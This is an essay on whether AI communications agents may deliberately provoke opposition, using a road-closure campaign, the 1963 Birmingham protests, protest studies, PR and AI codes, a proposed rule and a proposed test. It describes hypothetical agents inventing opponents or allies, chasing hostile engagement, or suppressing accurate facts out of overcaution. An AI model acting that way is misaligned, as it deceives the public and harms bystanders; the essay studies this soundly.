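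On Mill Lane, the likely users are parents scrolling through screenshots of furious drivers. They can feel they are on the right side without going to a council meeting, and they enjoy the feeling more when the drivers look more ridiculous. An agent that keeps supplying the screenshots encourages parents to misunderstand people they will have to live beside. This concern is about how an audience uses the material, so it isn't enough on its own to condemn a post. The same screenshot might amuse one parent and persuade another to write to the council. The concern also doesn't apply to all outrage, because anger at a real injustice can lead people to do something about it.

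### Whether the plan could survive an announcement

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret plans in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on politics and international law. He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. If a plan would fail once announced because everyone affected would resist it, the plan is probably unjust to them.

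The charity could openly state its plan for Draft B: "We are publishing this figure because it is accurate and relevant, and we expect drivers to dispute it." Drivers would still dispute it. For Draft C, it would have to say, "We are making fun of drivers so that their replies will advertise our campaign." Many drivers would then refuse to reply. Draft D would fail if the charity disclosed it, because an invented opponent only works on people who don't know it is invented.

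Taken literally, the test rules out too much. A surprise party fails it, and so does a shopper who doesn't reveal the most she would pay for a rug. Sissela Bok's version, in *Lying* (1978), handles these cases better. She asks whether a justification would convince reasonable people, including those on the receiving end, and whether the public could debate a practice openly and consent to it in advance. Drivers can accept that the police use some unmarked cars without knowing which ones. They would probably be less willing to accept a general practice in which campaigns insult a group to get free publicity from its replies, though some might if they planned to do the same to another group, such as cyclists.

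Friend's founder openly said that he had invited people to deface the posters, and the company still got its reaction, so it looks like a counterexample. But many passengers had probably written on the posters before they heard about the plan. Those who knew and wrote on them anyway had apparently decided that their warning was worth the publicity it gave Friend, so they can't complain that the company tricked them. Passing the test doesn't make an action right, though. Kant noted that someone with enough power has no need to hide an unjust plan, and an open provocation can still bring abuse on a bystander who never agreed to take part.

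How serious the wrong is depends on who suffers it and how much it harms them. A driver who spends two minutes on an irritated reply has suffered something like a prank. The wrong is worse if the agent picks people who are easy to upset, or if it can predict that a council officer will receive threats. The reason for provoking people also matters. Protesters whom the authorities have ignored for years may have a stronger reason than the charity, which wants to save £180.

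## The case for provocation in protest

The best-known defence of provoking opposition is Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), written while he was jailed in Alabama for leading protests against racial segregation. Eight clergymen had called the protests "unwise and untimely" and urged negotiation instead. King replied that he wanted negotiation too, and that the sit-ins and marches were meant to cause a crisis so serious that a community that had always refused to negotiate would have to.

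The protesters had tried talking first. In September 1962 the city's merchants promised to take down humiliating racial signs, and the movement suspended its demonstrations, but the signs stayed up. The organisers then held workshops where volunteers asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back.

King wrote that the protesters in Birmingham had brought existing tension into the open rather than created it. The clergymen also complained that peaceful protests led to violence. King said this was like blaming a robbed man for having money.

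### Counting on Bull Connor

Wyatt Tee Walker, who planned the campaign, described its methods in a 1985 interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with Reverend Wyatt Tee Walker*. He called the plan Project C, for "confrontation". He expected the other side to do something that would attract the media and win national sympathy, and he relied on Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the city's police and fire departments, to provide that reaction.

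Walker had learned from an earlier campaign in Albany, Georgia, where the police chief avoided brutality and the protests lost momentum. He thought Connor could have done the same. If Connor had let the marchers walk to City Hall and pray, Walker said, the protest would have been an old story after three or four days.

One Sunday a march started hours late, and a thousand onlookers had gathered. Someone taunted the police dogs. Only about a dozen people marched, but a news agency reported 1,100 marchers. Walker decided to delay later marches until people were home from work, so that a crowd would gather and the police would "do something silly".

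In May the organisers sent schoolchildren to march. When the jails were full, Connor's men turned fire hoses on the crowds, and newspapers around the world printed the pictures. On May 10 the organisers announced an agreement to desegregate the city's lunch counters, fitting rooms and drinking fountains within 90 days. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year.

Much of this campaign passes the no-objection question. The sit-ins and a boycott pressured shops at Easter, and black residents had a right to march to City Hall whether or not anyone tried to stop them. But Walker delayed the marches because a crowd made a police reaction more likely. Like the joke in Draft B, the delay was a provocation added to something worth doing anyway.

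The campaign drew criticism from people who opposed segregation as well as from those who supported it. The editor of the city's black newspaper called the protests "wasteful and worthless". Attorney General Robert Kennedy warned that a child might be hurt or killed, and Malcolm X said that real men didn't put their children on the firing line. Walker said he had expected this criticism and it didn't bother him, because six days in jail would teach the children more than six months in a segregated school. That doesn't answer Kennedy's concern for the children's safety.

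### When provoking people might be right

King's letter and Walker's plan suggest an argument with four premises:

1. People with the power to end a serious injustice are ignoring it.
2. The victims have tried the ordinary channels, and these have failed.
3. The opponents' reaction will reveal something true and relevant about them.
4. The protesters bear much of the cost themselves.

If all four are true, the protesters may have a strong enough reason to use their opponents' anger.

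Birmingham fits the first two premises unusually well. According to King, it had more unsolved bombings of black homes and churches than any other American city. Black residents could hardly vote Connor out, since only about a tenth of them were registered.

The third premise is that the reaction can prove the protesters' point. The hoses showed the rest of the country that Birmingham was using force to maintain segregation, which was what the protesters wanted people to know. The hoses were stronger evidence of this because the protesters were only walking to City Hall than they would have been if the protesters had been throwing stones.

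King's comparison of protesters to a robbed man is only partly right, because few people hope to be robbed. Walker was more like someone who carries cash openly down a street to prove that robbers work there. The robbers are still to blame, but he ought to consider who else might get hurt. By Walker's own account, many of the people the hoses knocked down beside a city park were bystanders.

The organisers took great risks themselves. Walker said goodbye to his wife and children without expecting to see them again. After the agreement, a bomb hit the motel where his family was staying, and a state trooper split his wife's head open with a rifle. King held that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. Having to accept suffering discourages people from provoking others over something trivial, though being willing to suffer doesn't prove that a cause is good,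 since people have gone to prison for terrible ones.

### Open conflict and fitting anger

Two philosophers offer more general reasons not to treat conflict and anger as failures. Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, argues in *On the Political* (2005) that democracy needs open conflict between real alternatives. She thinks that when politicians pretend everyone can agree, the conflict returns in worse forms, such as hostility between ethnic groups. She wants democratic institutions to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

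Mouffe's view is a good reason not to force the charity and the drivers into a false consensus. It supports Draft B more than Draft C, because Draft B gives drivers a claim to dispute while Draft C only insults them. Campaigners who use their opponents just for publicity aren't treating them as adversaries in Mouffe's sense, because they have no interest in what their opponents think.

In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be fitting even when it is counterproductive. If someone has wronged you, anger may be the right response, just as grief may be the right response to a death even though it brings nobody back. People who tell victims to calm down for the good of their cause often overlook this. Srinivasan thinks having to choose between fitting anger and their own interests is a further injustice to victims.

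This argument defends a protester whose anger loses votes. It doesn't show that she should act on her anger, since Srinivasan separates whether anger is fitting from what to do about it. It offers even less support to a sender who makes other people angry. The drivers' anger at Draft C may be fitting, which would count against the charity.

### What 1960s protests did to votes

The best evidence on whether such protests work comes from *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020), a study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It compares presidential votes in counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with votes in other counties, allowing for lasting differences between counties. In counties at least 90 percent white, nonviolent protests raised the vote share of the Democrats, the party closer to the civil rights movement, by about 1.6 percentage points. Violent protests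 lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

Counties near a violent protest might have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on April 4, 1968. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April has no other obvious way of changing votes in November. If drier places moved further towards the Republicans, the violence is the likely reason. By this method, violent protest lowered the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rain before the assassination, or after most of the protests had ended, made no detectable difference. Simpler comparisons of the same protests gave a much smaller loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

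Even the smaller loss, about 2 points, could have decided the election. When Wasow used that figure to simulate the election 10,000 times without the violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about 75 percent of the time.

The difference between provoking violence and committing it therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. Birmingham's organisers knew this. When onlookers threw rocks at the police, James Bevel, who had recruited the schoolchildren, went through the crowd warning, "If any cops get hurt, we're going to lose this fight."

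The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem also rose around the time of the campaign, from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. Wasow found that nonviolent protest had more influence on news and opinion when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. But his estimate for votes covers nonviolent protests in general, so it doesn't show how much Connor's violence added. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent unrest.

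### What experiments find about extreme tactics

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protest tactics that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, these tactics reduced support for the movement. In five, they also reduced support for its cause, largely regardless of people's earlier views. Feinberg says in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) that extreme protests against Donald Trump made people more willing to support him. He suggests that a little-known movement might start with extreme action to get noticed, then become more moderate to win support.

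One group's extreme tactics may also increase support for a more moderate group. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that used either peaceful marches or radical tactics such as dousing meat trucks with blood. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 if the first group had used radical tactics and 5.01 if it had not. A similar experiment on climate groups, which used a different scale, found support of 73.2 and 69.3 respectively.

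The moderate group apparently looked more reasonable by comparison. The effect came from the first group's tactics, since radical demands made little difference. But in the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained. Simpson and colleagues also note that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast.

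Polling from Britain showed a similar pattern outside an experiment. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites Ostarek and colleagues' study of a 2022 wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 percent before the protests to 53.7 percent after. The fund has an interest in this result because it gives money to disruptive climate groups, and such polls can't rule out other causes.

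Later experiments on climate protest have been less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* used a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Some read about a peaceful march, and others read about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group and for climate policies. The extreme protests also did not increase support for moderate groups.

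Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, came closest to testing Walker's theory. They gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of a news story about a climate protest in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park, blocked a street, or blocked a street and faced violence from a driver. People rated their support for the protesters' actions from 1 to 11. The park protest averaged 8.0, the blockade 5.9 and the blockade with violence 5.6. Support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three groups.

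The violence won the protesters no sympathy, and Green voters, their natural allies, rated the actions lower when it occurred. That may be because the attacker was a member of the public whom the protesters had delayed, whereas Connor was an official defending the system that civil rights protesters opposed. However, the sample was not representative, and for ethical reasons the story described fairly mild violence. Participants also only read about a scuffle, which is very different from seeing photographs of fire hoses turned on children.

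Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. The table compares the results of all these experiments.

| | The group or its actions | The wider cause | Moderate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support | Less support in five of six | Not reported |
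| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | No detectable change | More support |
| French experiment | Less support | Less support | No detectable change |
| Joly and colleagues | Less support for the actions | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Nylund and colleagues | Less support | No detectable change | Not reported |

Extreme tactics consistently made people think less of the protest or the group behind it. It is still unclear whether they also damage the cause or help moderate groups.

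None of these experiments measured the benefit of attention, because every participant had to read about a protest. Outside an experiment, most people never hear about a peaceful march. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and persuades 3 percent of them, or 300. A blockade that reaches 100,000 and persuades 1 percent gains 1,000 supporters, so it does better despite persuading a smaller share. But if the blockade puts off more people than it persuades, a larger audience makes the loss bigger.

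The finding about moderate groups could also tempt a communications agent to deceive people. If a radical group makes the charity look reasonable, the agent could invent one, perhaps a Mill Lane Car Ban League that threatens to let down drivers' tyres. This would be the same kind of deception as Draft D, except that the agent would invent an ally instead of an opponent.

### Whether the defence covers an agent

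The case for provocation in Birmingham depended on who was protesting, what they had already tried and what they risked. A communications agent may differ from the protesters in all three respects.

**A serious injustice.** An agent may work for anyone, and many principals sincerely believe that the authorities are ignoring a serious injustice. The drivers on Mill Lane believe this too, and some of them may need the road to reach an elderly parent. If the agent provokes people for every principal who makes this claim, the exception covers almost everyone. The agent could check some facts, such as how many people can vote or how many crimes the police have left unsolved. But deciding which grievances are serious enough would give the agent, or the company that built it, a great deal of political power.

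**Failed channels.** King could point to a broken promise and to people whom the state had kept from voting, but the charity has an upcoming council vote and a public consultation that anyone can answer. An agent also makes ordinary channels easier to use, since it can help hundreds of parents write to their councillors in their own words. It may still mistake a lack of shares for evidence that nobody will listen, when it shows only that the post didn't spread.

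**A revealing reaction.** Walker also selected for a reaction, by choosing a city where he expected the police to behave badly. But that reaction revealed how officials used public power, whereas an agent can look for a reaction from anyone. Suppose each driver has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of replying abusively to a provocation. If the agent provokes 5,000 drivers, the chance of at least one abusive reply is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The agent can find an abusive driver even in a town where almost everyone is polite, so the reply is very little evidence of how drivers behave in general.

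Walker's plan called for 300 people willing to spend at least five days each in jail, which is a strong reason not to start a confrontation lightly. Nobody can jail an agent, and another thousand provocations may cost its principal almost nothing. The burden is more likely to fall on the targets, and perhaps on the school receptionist who answers the phone.

The Birmingham campaign got the country's attention partly because few others were doing anything like it. If thousands of agents provoked people every day, they would compete for the same attention, just as books banned in large batches shared any publicity. A group with a serious grievance would find it harder to be noticed.

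### The principal's grievance

Someone could fairly object that the agent doesn't need a grievance or a body to put at risk, because its principal has both. Suppose wheelchair users have spent years asking a bus company for ramps, and decide to block a bus and accept arrest. If they ask an agent only to write the announcement, the injustice, the failed requests and the risk are all still theirs.

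This is a good reply when people have chosen the provocation and will answer for it publicly. It is weaker when the agent found the provocation by testing fifty drafts and nobody read the one that tested best, and it also weakens as the number of messages grows. Ten wheelchair users who can take responsibility for one blockade can't credibly claim to have chosen 5,000 personalised insults to bus drivers.

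Another objection is that a ban would favour those who already have attention. A large bus company can buy adverts and telephone a minister. Wasow describes disruption as a way for groups without such access to get on the news. If agents refused to provoke anyone, a rich organisation could still hire a public relations firm to do it, but a poor group might have no other help.

That is a drawback of a ban, but allowing provocation might not help weak groups much. Rich organisations can run more agents and test more drafts, and rude tweets increased engagement only for startups that already had venture capital. A poor group may therefore gain less than its powerful opponents if provocation is allowed.

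A ban on provocation by agents would also leave people free to protest. The wheelchair users could still block the bus, and their agent could still publicise their reasons, film the company's response and state facts the company would hate. All of that would be worth doing even if the company didn't object to the messages.

A ban on deliberate provocation by AI agents would be hardest on people who can't protest in person, such as those too ill to leave home. They may have a serious grievance and years of unanswered letters, but they can't sit in front of a bus. A provocative message may be the closest they can get to a sit-in, and they could still sign it and take responsibility for the consequences.

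## Rules a communications agent should follow

A good rule for communications agents would allow provocation on behalf of people who can't protest in person, without letting every campaign mock its neighbours. Existing rules don't make that distinction, because most of them deal with deception.

### Professional codes

PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* sets out the code of the main American association for public relations practitioners. Members must be accurate, correct their mistakes promptly and reveal who is behind the causes they represent. The code's examples of misconduct include letter-writing campaigns for undisclosed interests and paying people to pose as volunteers at public hearings. Draft D plainly breaks the code because it uses an invented association of drivers, and false bait plainly breaks it too. Draft C follows the code because it contains nothing false and carries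 the charity's name. PRSA has stopped emphasising enforcement, so a member who breaks the code may lose very little.

The International Public Relations Association's *Code of Conduct* (2011) has similar clauses on falsehood and front groups. Members must also create the conditions for dialogue and recognise everyone's right to state their case. Mocking drivers seems a poor way to start a dialogue, but the duty is so general that the charity could claim to have met it because its joke prompted dozens of drivers to state their case.

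At least one professional body has punished provocation. The British firm Bell Pottinger worked in South Africa for Oakbay Capital, owned by the wealthy Gupta family. According to DW, its campaign portrayed opponents of President Jacob Zuma as agents of "white monopoly capital". The British trade body PRCA (2017) found the campaign likely to inflame racial discord and expelled the firm for at least five years. Its decision did not depend on whether the messages were true. After reading the documents Bell Pottinger had given its client, the disciplinary committee found it implausible that the racial theme was accidental.

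Board Agenda (2017) reported that one of the clauses the firm broke required members to work "without causing offence" on grounds such as race or religion. PRCA's July 2024 code has no such clause. It still requires members to consider the public interest and to avoid bringing the profession into disrepute, but it is unclear whether that covers a joke about drivers. Discipline is also slow. In the timeline from PRCA (2017), two months passed between the complaint and the announcement of the expulsion. With a similar delay, the council would probably have voted on Mill Lane before any expulsion was announced.

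These bodies agree that people must answer for what their software does. PRSA holds whoever was overseeing the system when it made the mistake accountable. The president of CIPR, Britain's chartered institute for the profession, said its AI guide would help practitioners stay accountable for work they put their name to (CIPR, 2026). So the charity can't excuse Draft C by saying the agent picked it. But the agent can't work out which draft to send just from knowing who is accountable.

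### Advertising codes

Advertising codes come closer to covering truthful provocation. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes a code that many national advertising codes follow. The latest edition, ICC (2024), bars advertisers from denigrating any person or group, or seeking to bring them into public contempt or ridicule, with no exception for true statements. A bicycle shop that used Draft C to promote itself would probably break this rule.

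The charity probably wouldn't, because the code does not cover political campaigns or statements on public policy. The clause also covers ridicule but not the reason for choosing a message, so the shop could post "Cyclists pay for the roads too", which is true and ridicules nobody, purely because it always starts an argument.

Under ICC's code, people are responsible for their own comments, but an advertiser becomes responsible for any comment that it wrote or reuses. If, after a row began, the shop's agent put drivers' abusive replies into an advert under the words "This is what we are up against", the shop would be responsible for those replies too. ICC also makes advertisers responsible for what their AI produces. In its guide *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026), ICC asks companies to decide who has ultimate responsibility and to match their oversight to the risk of harm.

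CAP's *Harm and offence*, part of the UK advertising code, comes closest to banning truthful provocation. It forbids advertisers to use a shocking claim or image "merely to attract attention". The word "merely" means the shock must have another purpose, which is part of what the no-objection question checks.

CAP's guidance describes how the regulator has applied its rules on distress. The regulator cleared an upsetting advert about suicide because its message, which encouraged people to look for hidden distress and seek help, justified the upset. It upheld complaints against a life insurance company that had used a picture of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. Draft C would probably pass, because a joke about walking two hundred metres is hardly shocking and the code allows adverts that are merely distasteful.

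### Law, platforms and AI developers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) governs political advertising and, according to the European Commission, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers messages designed to influence a regulatory process, including a local one, so if Mill Lane were in Dublin, a paid advert for closing it might count as political. EPD's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), a guide for civil society groups, gives the example of a charity that pays an agency to prepare a billboard. The publisher would have to label the advert, name its sponsor and, where feasible, report its reach. The regulation doesn't regulate the content of adverts, so Draft C would need the same label as Draft A.

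The labelling rules may even slightly favour provocation, because they don't apply to a post that a user uploads and a platform spreads without payment. If the charity paid to advertise Draft A, the advert would need a label, but Draft C wouldn't need one if the charity just posted it and angry drivers spread it.

The regulation's limits on targeting are more useful. A campaign that uses personal data to target political adverts online needs people's explicit consent, given separately for that purpose, and shouldn't use data obtained from third parties. Without that consent, the charity could not legally pay to show its joke only to people whose data suggest they drive to the school.

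The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A driver who writes an irritated reply hasn't suffered significant harm. The ban might apply if an agent deceived someone into doing something dangerous, but Draft C does nothing close to that.

Platforms mostly act against fake accounts. Meta removes networks in which fake accounts are central to an effort to manipulate public debate, a policy that would cover Draft D if the charity ran it at any scale. Since 2017 Facebook has also demoted engagement bait, meaning posts that goad people into liking, sharing or commenting. Facebook wrote these rules for posts such as "Comment YES if you love your mum", and Draft C never asks for a comment.

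AI developers have their own rules. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience, but not content that exploits a particular group's characteristics to manipulate its views. OpenAI's usage policies were stricter, and the October 2025 version prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, that would stop the agent from sending even Draft A, since the charity is lobbying a council.

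Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should appeal to people's emotions only when this is accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Both standards count against Draft C, but they mainly govern how Claude itself influences people. Whether Claude may help a charity influence drivers depends on a broader judgement about harm, and a mild joke would probably be acceptable. Anthropic's usage policy separately bars artificial political movements that misrepresent their source or size, and Draft D would be one.

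| | Foreseen opposition | Opposition provoked by a true message | Fabricated opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRSA | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| IPRA | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| ICC, for commercial adverts | Allowed without ridicule | Allowed without ridicule | Forbidden |
| CAP's rules on harm and offence | Allowed within limits on offence | Forbidden if shocking merely for attention | Not addressed |
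| EU political advertising rules | Allowed | Allowed | Paid adverts must name the real sponsor |
| EU AI Act | Allowed | Forbidden only if manipulative and seriously harmful | Forbidden only if seriously harmful |
| Platforms | Allowed | Sometimes demoted | Often removed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No specific rule | No specific rule | Forbidden |

An agent that obeyed all of these rules could still choose a true message because it would make people angry.

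### Three candidate rules

The simplest way to close this gap is to ban the agent from ever choosing a message in order to provoke opposition. This ban would allow Drafts A and B but not C and D.

A ban on deliberate provocation is easy to state, but an agent might apply it too widely. If its developer penalises it whenever a message starts a row, the agent will learn to avoid rows, whatever their cause. It would then send Draft A instead of Draft B and leave out an accurate survey figure that parents would want to know. A ban would also stop the agent from helping a protest group whose only realistic way to be heard is to provoke a powerful organisation.

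The opposite approach is to permit anything lawful and true. This treats every cause alike, and nobody has to work out why the agent chose a message. It allows Drafts A, B and C and forbids the invented claim about injured children. It also forbids Draft D if "true" covers who is speaking as well as what they say.

This rule is harder to apply than it looks because people disagree about what is true. Dominic Cummings, for example, still defends the £350 million figure. The rule also lets the agent search for the true statement that will anger people most. Suppose one of the drivers who object to the closure was fined for speeding in 2019, and the local paper reported it. The agent could lawfully republish this accurate report to provoke his friends into defending him.

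The third candidate is a default against provocation, with a narrow exception. It is a proposal made here, and no professional body, regulator or AI company is known to have adopted it. It has four parts:

1. The agent chooses each message for what it would achieve if nobody objected to it.
2. The agent does not soften a true message merely because people will object.
3. The agent never uses false bait or fabricated opposition, and never sets out to provoke private individuals.
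4. The agent may otherwise provoke opposition only if the message is true, the target is powerful and its own conduct is at issue, and a person who understands the plan has approved it and will answer for it publicly.

### How the default works

Under the first part of the rule, the agent sends Draft B, which would have been worth the most in the earlier scoring example if nobody had objected. The agent also cuts any joke that would help the draft only by drawing angry replies.

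The second part protects Draft B from an overcautious agent. Drivers may hate the survey figure, but it is accurate and relevant to the council's decision. The charity may still prefer Draft A if it thinks the figure will lose more support than it wins. The charity should make that decision, so the agent should explain the trade-off instead of quietly removing the figure.

The agent should treat the risk of putting someone in danger differently from the risk of drawing objections. If it expects people to threaten the council officer who drew the map, it should leave out the officer's name, since the survey figure is just as effective without it.

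The prohibitions in the third part have no exceptions because the charity's approval can't put right a wrong done to somebody else. Neighbours who believe Mill Lane Drivers United is real are deceived even if the charity's trustees voted for the plan. A private driver whom the agent singles out has no press office to help him reply, and he may still be dealing with strangers' messages after the council has voted. The agent can still make ordinary criticisms. If a driver leading the campaign against the closure makes a false claim, the agent can correct it, but it can't choose the wording most likely to make him lose his temper.

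### When the agent may provoke

Suppose several of the wheelchair users who want ramps on their buses are too ill to leave home. The bus company promised ramps three years ago and has not answered their last forty letters. The wheelchair users ask an agent to design a spoof certificate thanking the company for "three years of careful thought about ramps". They plan to post it publicly, hoping for an indignant reply that newspapers will report.

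The certificate fails the no-objection question because, if the company ignored it, a plain account of the broken promise would have been more useful. The agent therefore needs the exception.

**A true message.** The promise, its date and the unanswered letters must all be real, and the agent can check them against the company's announcement and the group's records. Readers must also be able to tell that the certificate is a joke.

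**The target must be powerful.** The bus company controls whether its buses have ramps, and it has the means to reply in public. The agent can check both facts without deciding how serious the injustice is. The message must also be about the target's own conduct. The group couldn't use the exception to provoke bus drivers, who didn't make the promise, or the chief executive's family. A council can be a powerful target, but not its junior staff. Individual councillors are a harder case, because they hold public power but may face abuse at home. The agent should target the council's decisions and leave councillors' private lives alone.

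**A person must make an informed decision.** The agent must tell the group plainly that the certificate relies on an angry reaction, and show it the best alternative that doesn't. It should also say who else might be drawn into the dispute. A person then approves that certificate individually, not as part of a batch of drafts.

The group takes public responsibility by signing the certificate and admitting, if asked, that it hoped for a reaction. This shouldn't spoil the plan, because the company would have to explain the missing ramps even if it knew what the group wanted.

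The exception doesn't depend on whether the cause is good. Drivers could use it against a council that had broken a promise to them. The exception also doesn't override stricter rules, so a company that ridiculed a powerful rival in an advert could still break the ICC code.

| | Complete ban | Lawful and true | Default with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A, the plain statement | Send | Send | Send |
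| Draft B, the survey figure | Send | Send | Send |
| Draft C, the joke about drivers | Refuse | Send | Refuse |
| Draft C with an invented accident figure | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Draft D, the invented opponents | Refuse | Refuse if "true" covers authorship | Refuse |
| The spoof certificate | Refuse | Send | Send if a person gives informed approval |

The charity couldn't use the exception to justify Draft C. Its trustees might happily sign the joke, but the drivers of Mill Lane are private individuals, and the council, not the drivers, decides whether to close the street.

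### Whether anyone can judge intent

Compliance with this rule can be checked, although critics may say that nobody can know why an agent chose a message. The rule concerns how the agent selects messages, and software can leave better evidence of that than a person does. PRCA's committee had to infer Bell Pottinger's aims from documents and from what followed. A charity can keep every draft, score and instruction, then check whether its agent would have chosen a different draft if angry replies had not counted toward the score.

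Some cases will stay doubtful. An agent might call an insult satire, or write only provocative drafts so that one of them has to be chosen. When the agent can't tell whether material would be worth sending even if nobody objected to it, it should send accurate, relevant facts but cut mockery. Some good jokes will be lost this way, but the public will seldom lose information it needs.

The number of complaints shouldn't determine whether a message is withdrawn, because the angriest readers would then decide what the charity could publish. Drivers, for example, could report Draft B as provocation simply because the figure embarrassed them.

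### Whether rivals would take advantage

A charity that refuses to provoke may lose ground to a campaign that does. The rule doesn't remove that risk, but the charity can still rebut the drivers' claims, quote their insults accurately, publish facts they would rather keep quiet, and pay to advertise Draft A. It can't respond to the campaign agent's insults against parents by insulting drivers in general.

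The rule would work better if it bound both sides. Professional bodies can't do much, since the PRCA expelled Bell Pottinger but has no power over a firm that never joined. AI developers are better placed, because many rival campaigns use models from the same few companies. If a developer built the rule into its model as a default, it would bind both the charity and the drivers. Either could switch to a model that anyone can download and modify, so some agents would escape the rule. Platforms could reduce the temptation to provoke by giving less weight to hostile replies, whoever wrote the post.

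### The burden on outsiders

The rule still burdens groups that struggle to get attention, because the exception helps a group only if its opponent is powerful and somebody is willing to sign.

Requiring individual approval at least burdens large campaigns more than small ones. If checking one message properly takes ten minutes, the wheelchair users would spend ten minutes on their certificate, while a company sending 5,000 personalised provocations would need more than 800 hours of staff time.

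However, signing can be dangerous. A dissident who publicly mocks a government may go to prison, so the fourth part of the rule would deny her the exception. The agent could still help her publish a true account of what the government had done, even if it angered officials. The account could be anonymous, because withholding a name is different from inventing an opponent. If she wanted to provoke the government deliberately, an exile organisation or a newspaper could take public responsibility in her place, provided that it understood the plan and had checked the facts. Some dissidents will not know any such organisation. If mockery is lawful in their country, this rule would leave them worse off than one that allowed anything lawful and true.

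## How to test an agent for deliberate provocation

A test has to establish why an agent chose a message, because that reason determines whether the agent followed the proposed rule. Scoring every message for toxicity and rejecting the worst would catch the wrong messages, although it would be easier.

### Why toxicity scores are not enough

A toxicity score measures wording, so Draft C would probably pass. A furious post by a parent whose child has just been hit by a car might fail, even though she isn't trying to provoke anyone.

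Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, has been the standard tool. It scores a short piece of text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) explains that it therefore tends to label replies that argue against hate as hateful, and to miss hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognize. On congressional tweets, its best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged. Google is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, so a test built on it would soon need a different scorer.

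Language models are the likely replacement, but they make mistakes too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" and 51 percent of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent of the same groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It could therefore wrongly flag a charity's patient answers to a driver's objections, which will use "you" a lot.

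Rage-bait detectors come closer to testing for deliberate provocation. Qi, Ito and colleagues built one for Japanese posts on X (*From Detection to Characterization*, 2026). One of their examples of rage bait is the non-abusive remark that people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing. The detector's labels matched another language model's on 84 percent of test posts. But two people who independently labelled 200 posts agreed on only 78.5 percent, and they would have agreed on about half by chance. Motive is hard to judge from a finished post because nobody can see what else the sender might have posted.

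To test whether an agent provokes people deliberately, a tester can offer it several drafts, change what earns it points, and see whether its choice changes. Nobody seems to have published such a test for provocation, so the four designs below are proposals, though each borrows from published work.

### Stop counting opponents' replies

The reply test has four steps:

1. The tester collects many disputes and writes two true messages for each, one that makes the case plainly and one that mocks the other side.
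2. The agent receives both drafts, with a forecast of how supporters and opponents will react to each.
3. In half the runs, opponents' replies count towards the agent's score. In the other half they don't, but the drafts and forecasts stay the same.
4. The tester counts how often the agent picks the provocative draft under each scoring rule.

The agent expects the drivers to be just as angry in both halves. Only the score changes, which avoids the ambiguity in the explosives trial by Ward and colleagues.

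Suppose the agent picks the provocative draft in 60 of 100 runs when hostile replies count toward its goal, and in 20 of 100 when they don't. The gap of 40 percentage points measures how much the usefulness of hostility affects its choice. The 20 provocative choices it makes when hostile replies don't count must have another cause, perhaps that the agent expects the joke to amuse parents.

The tester should report both rates as well as the gap. An agent that picks the provocative draft 90 times under either rule has a gap of zero, but it still provokes people often. It may be ignoring its score, or mocking people for some other reason.

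A different set of 100 runs would give a slightly different gap. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = √0.004 ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points

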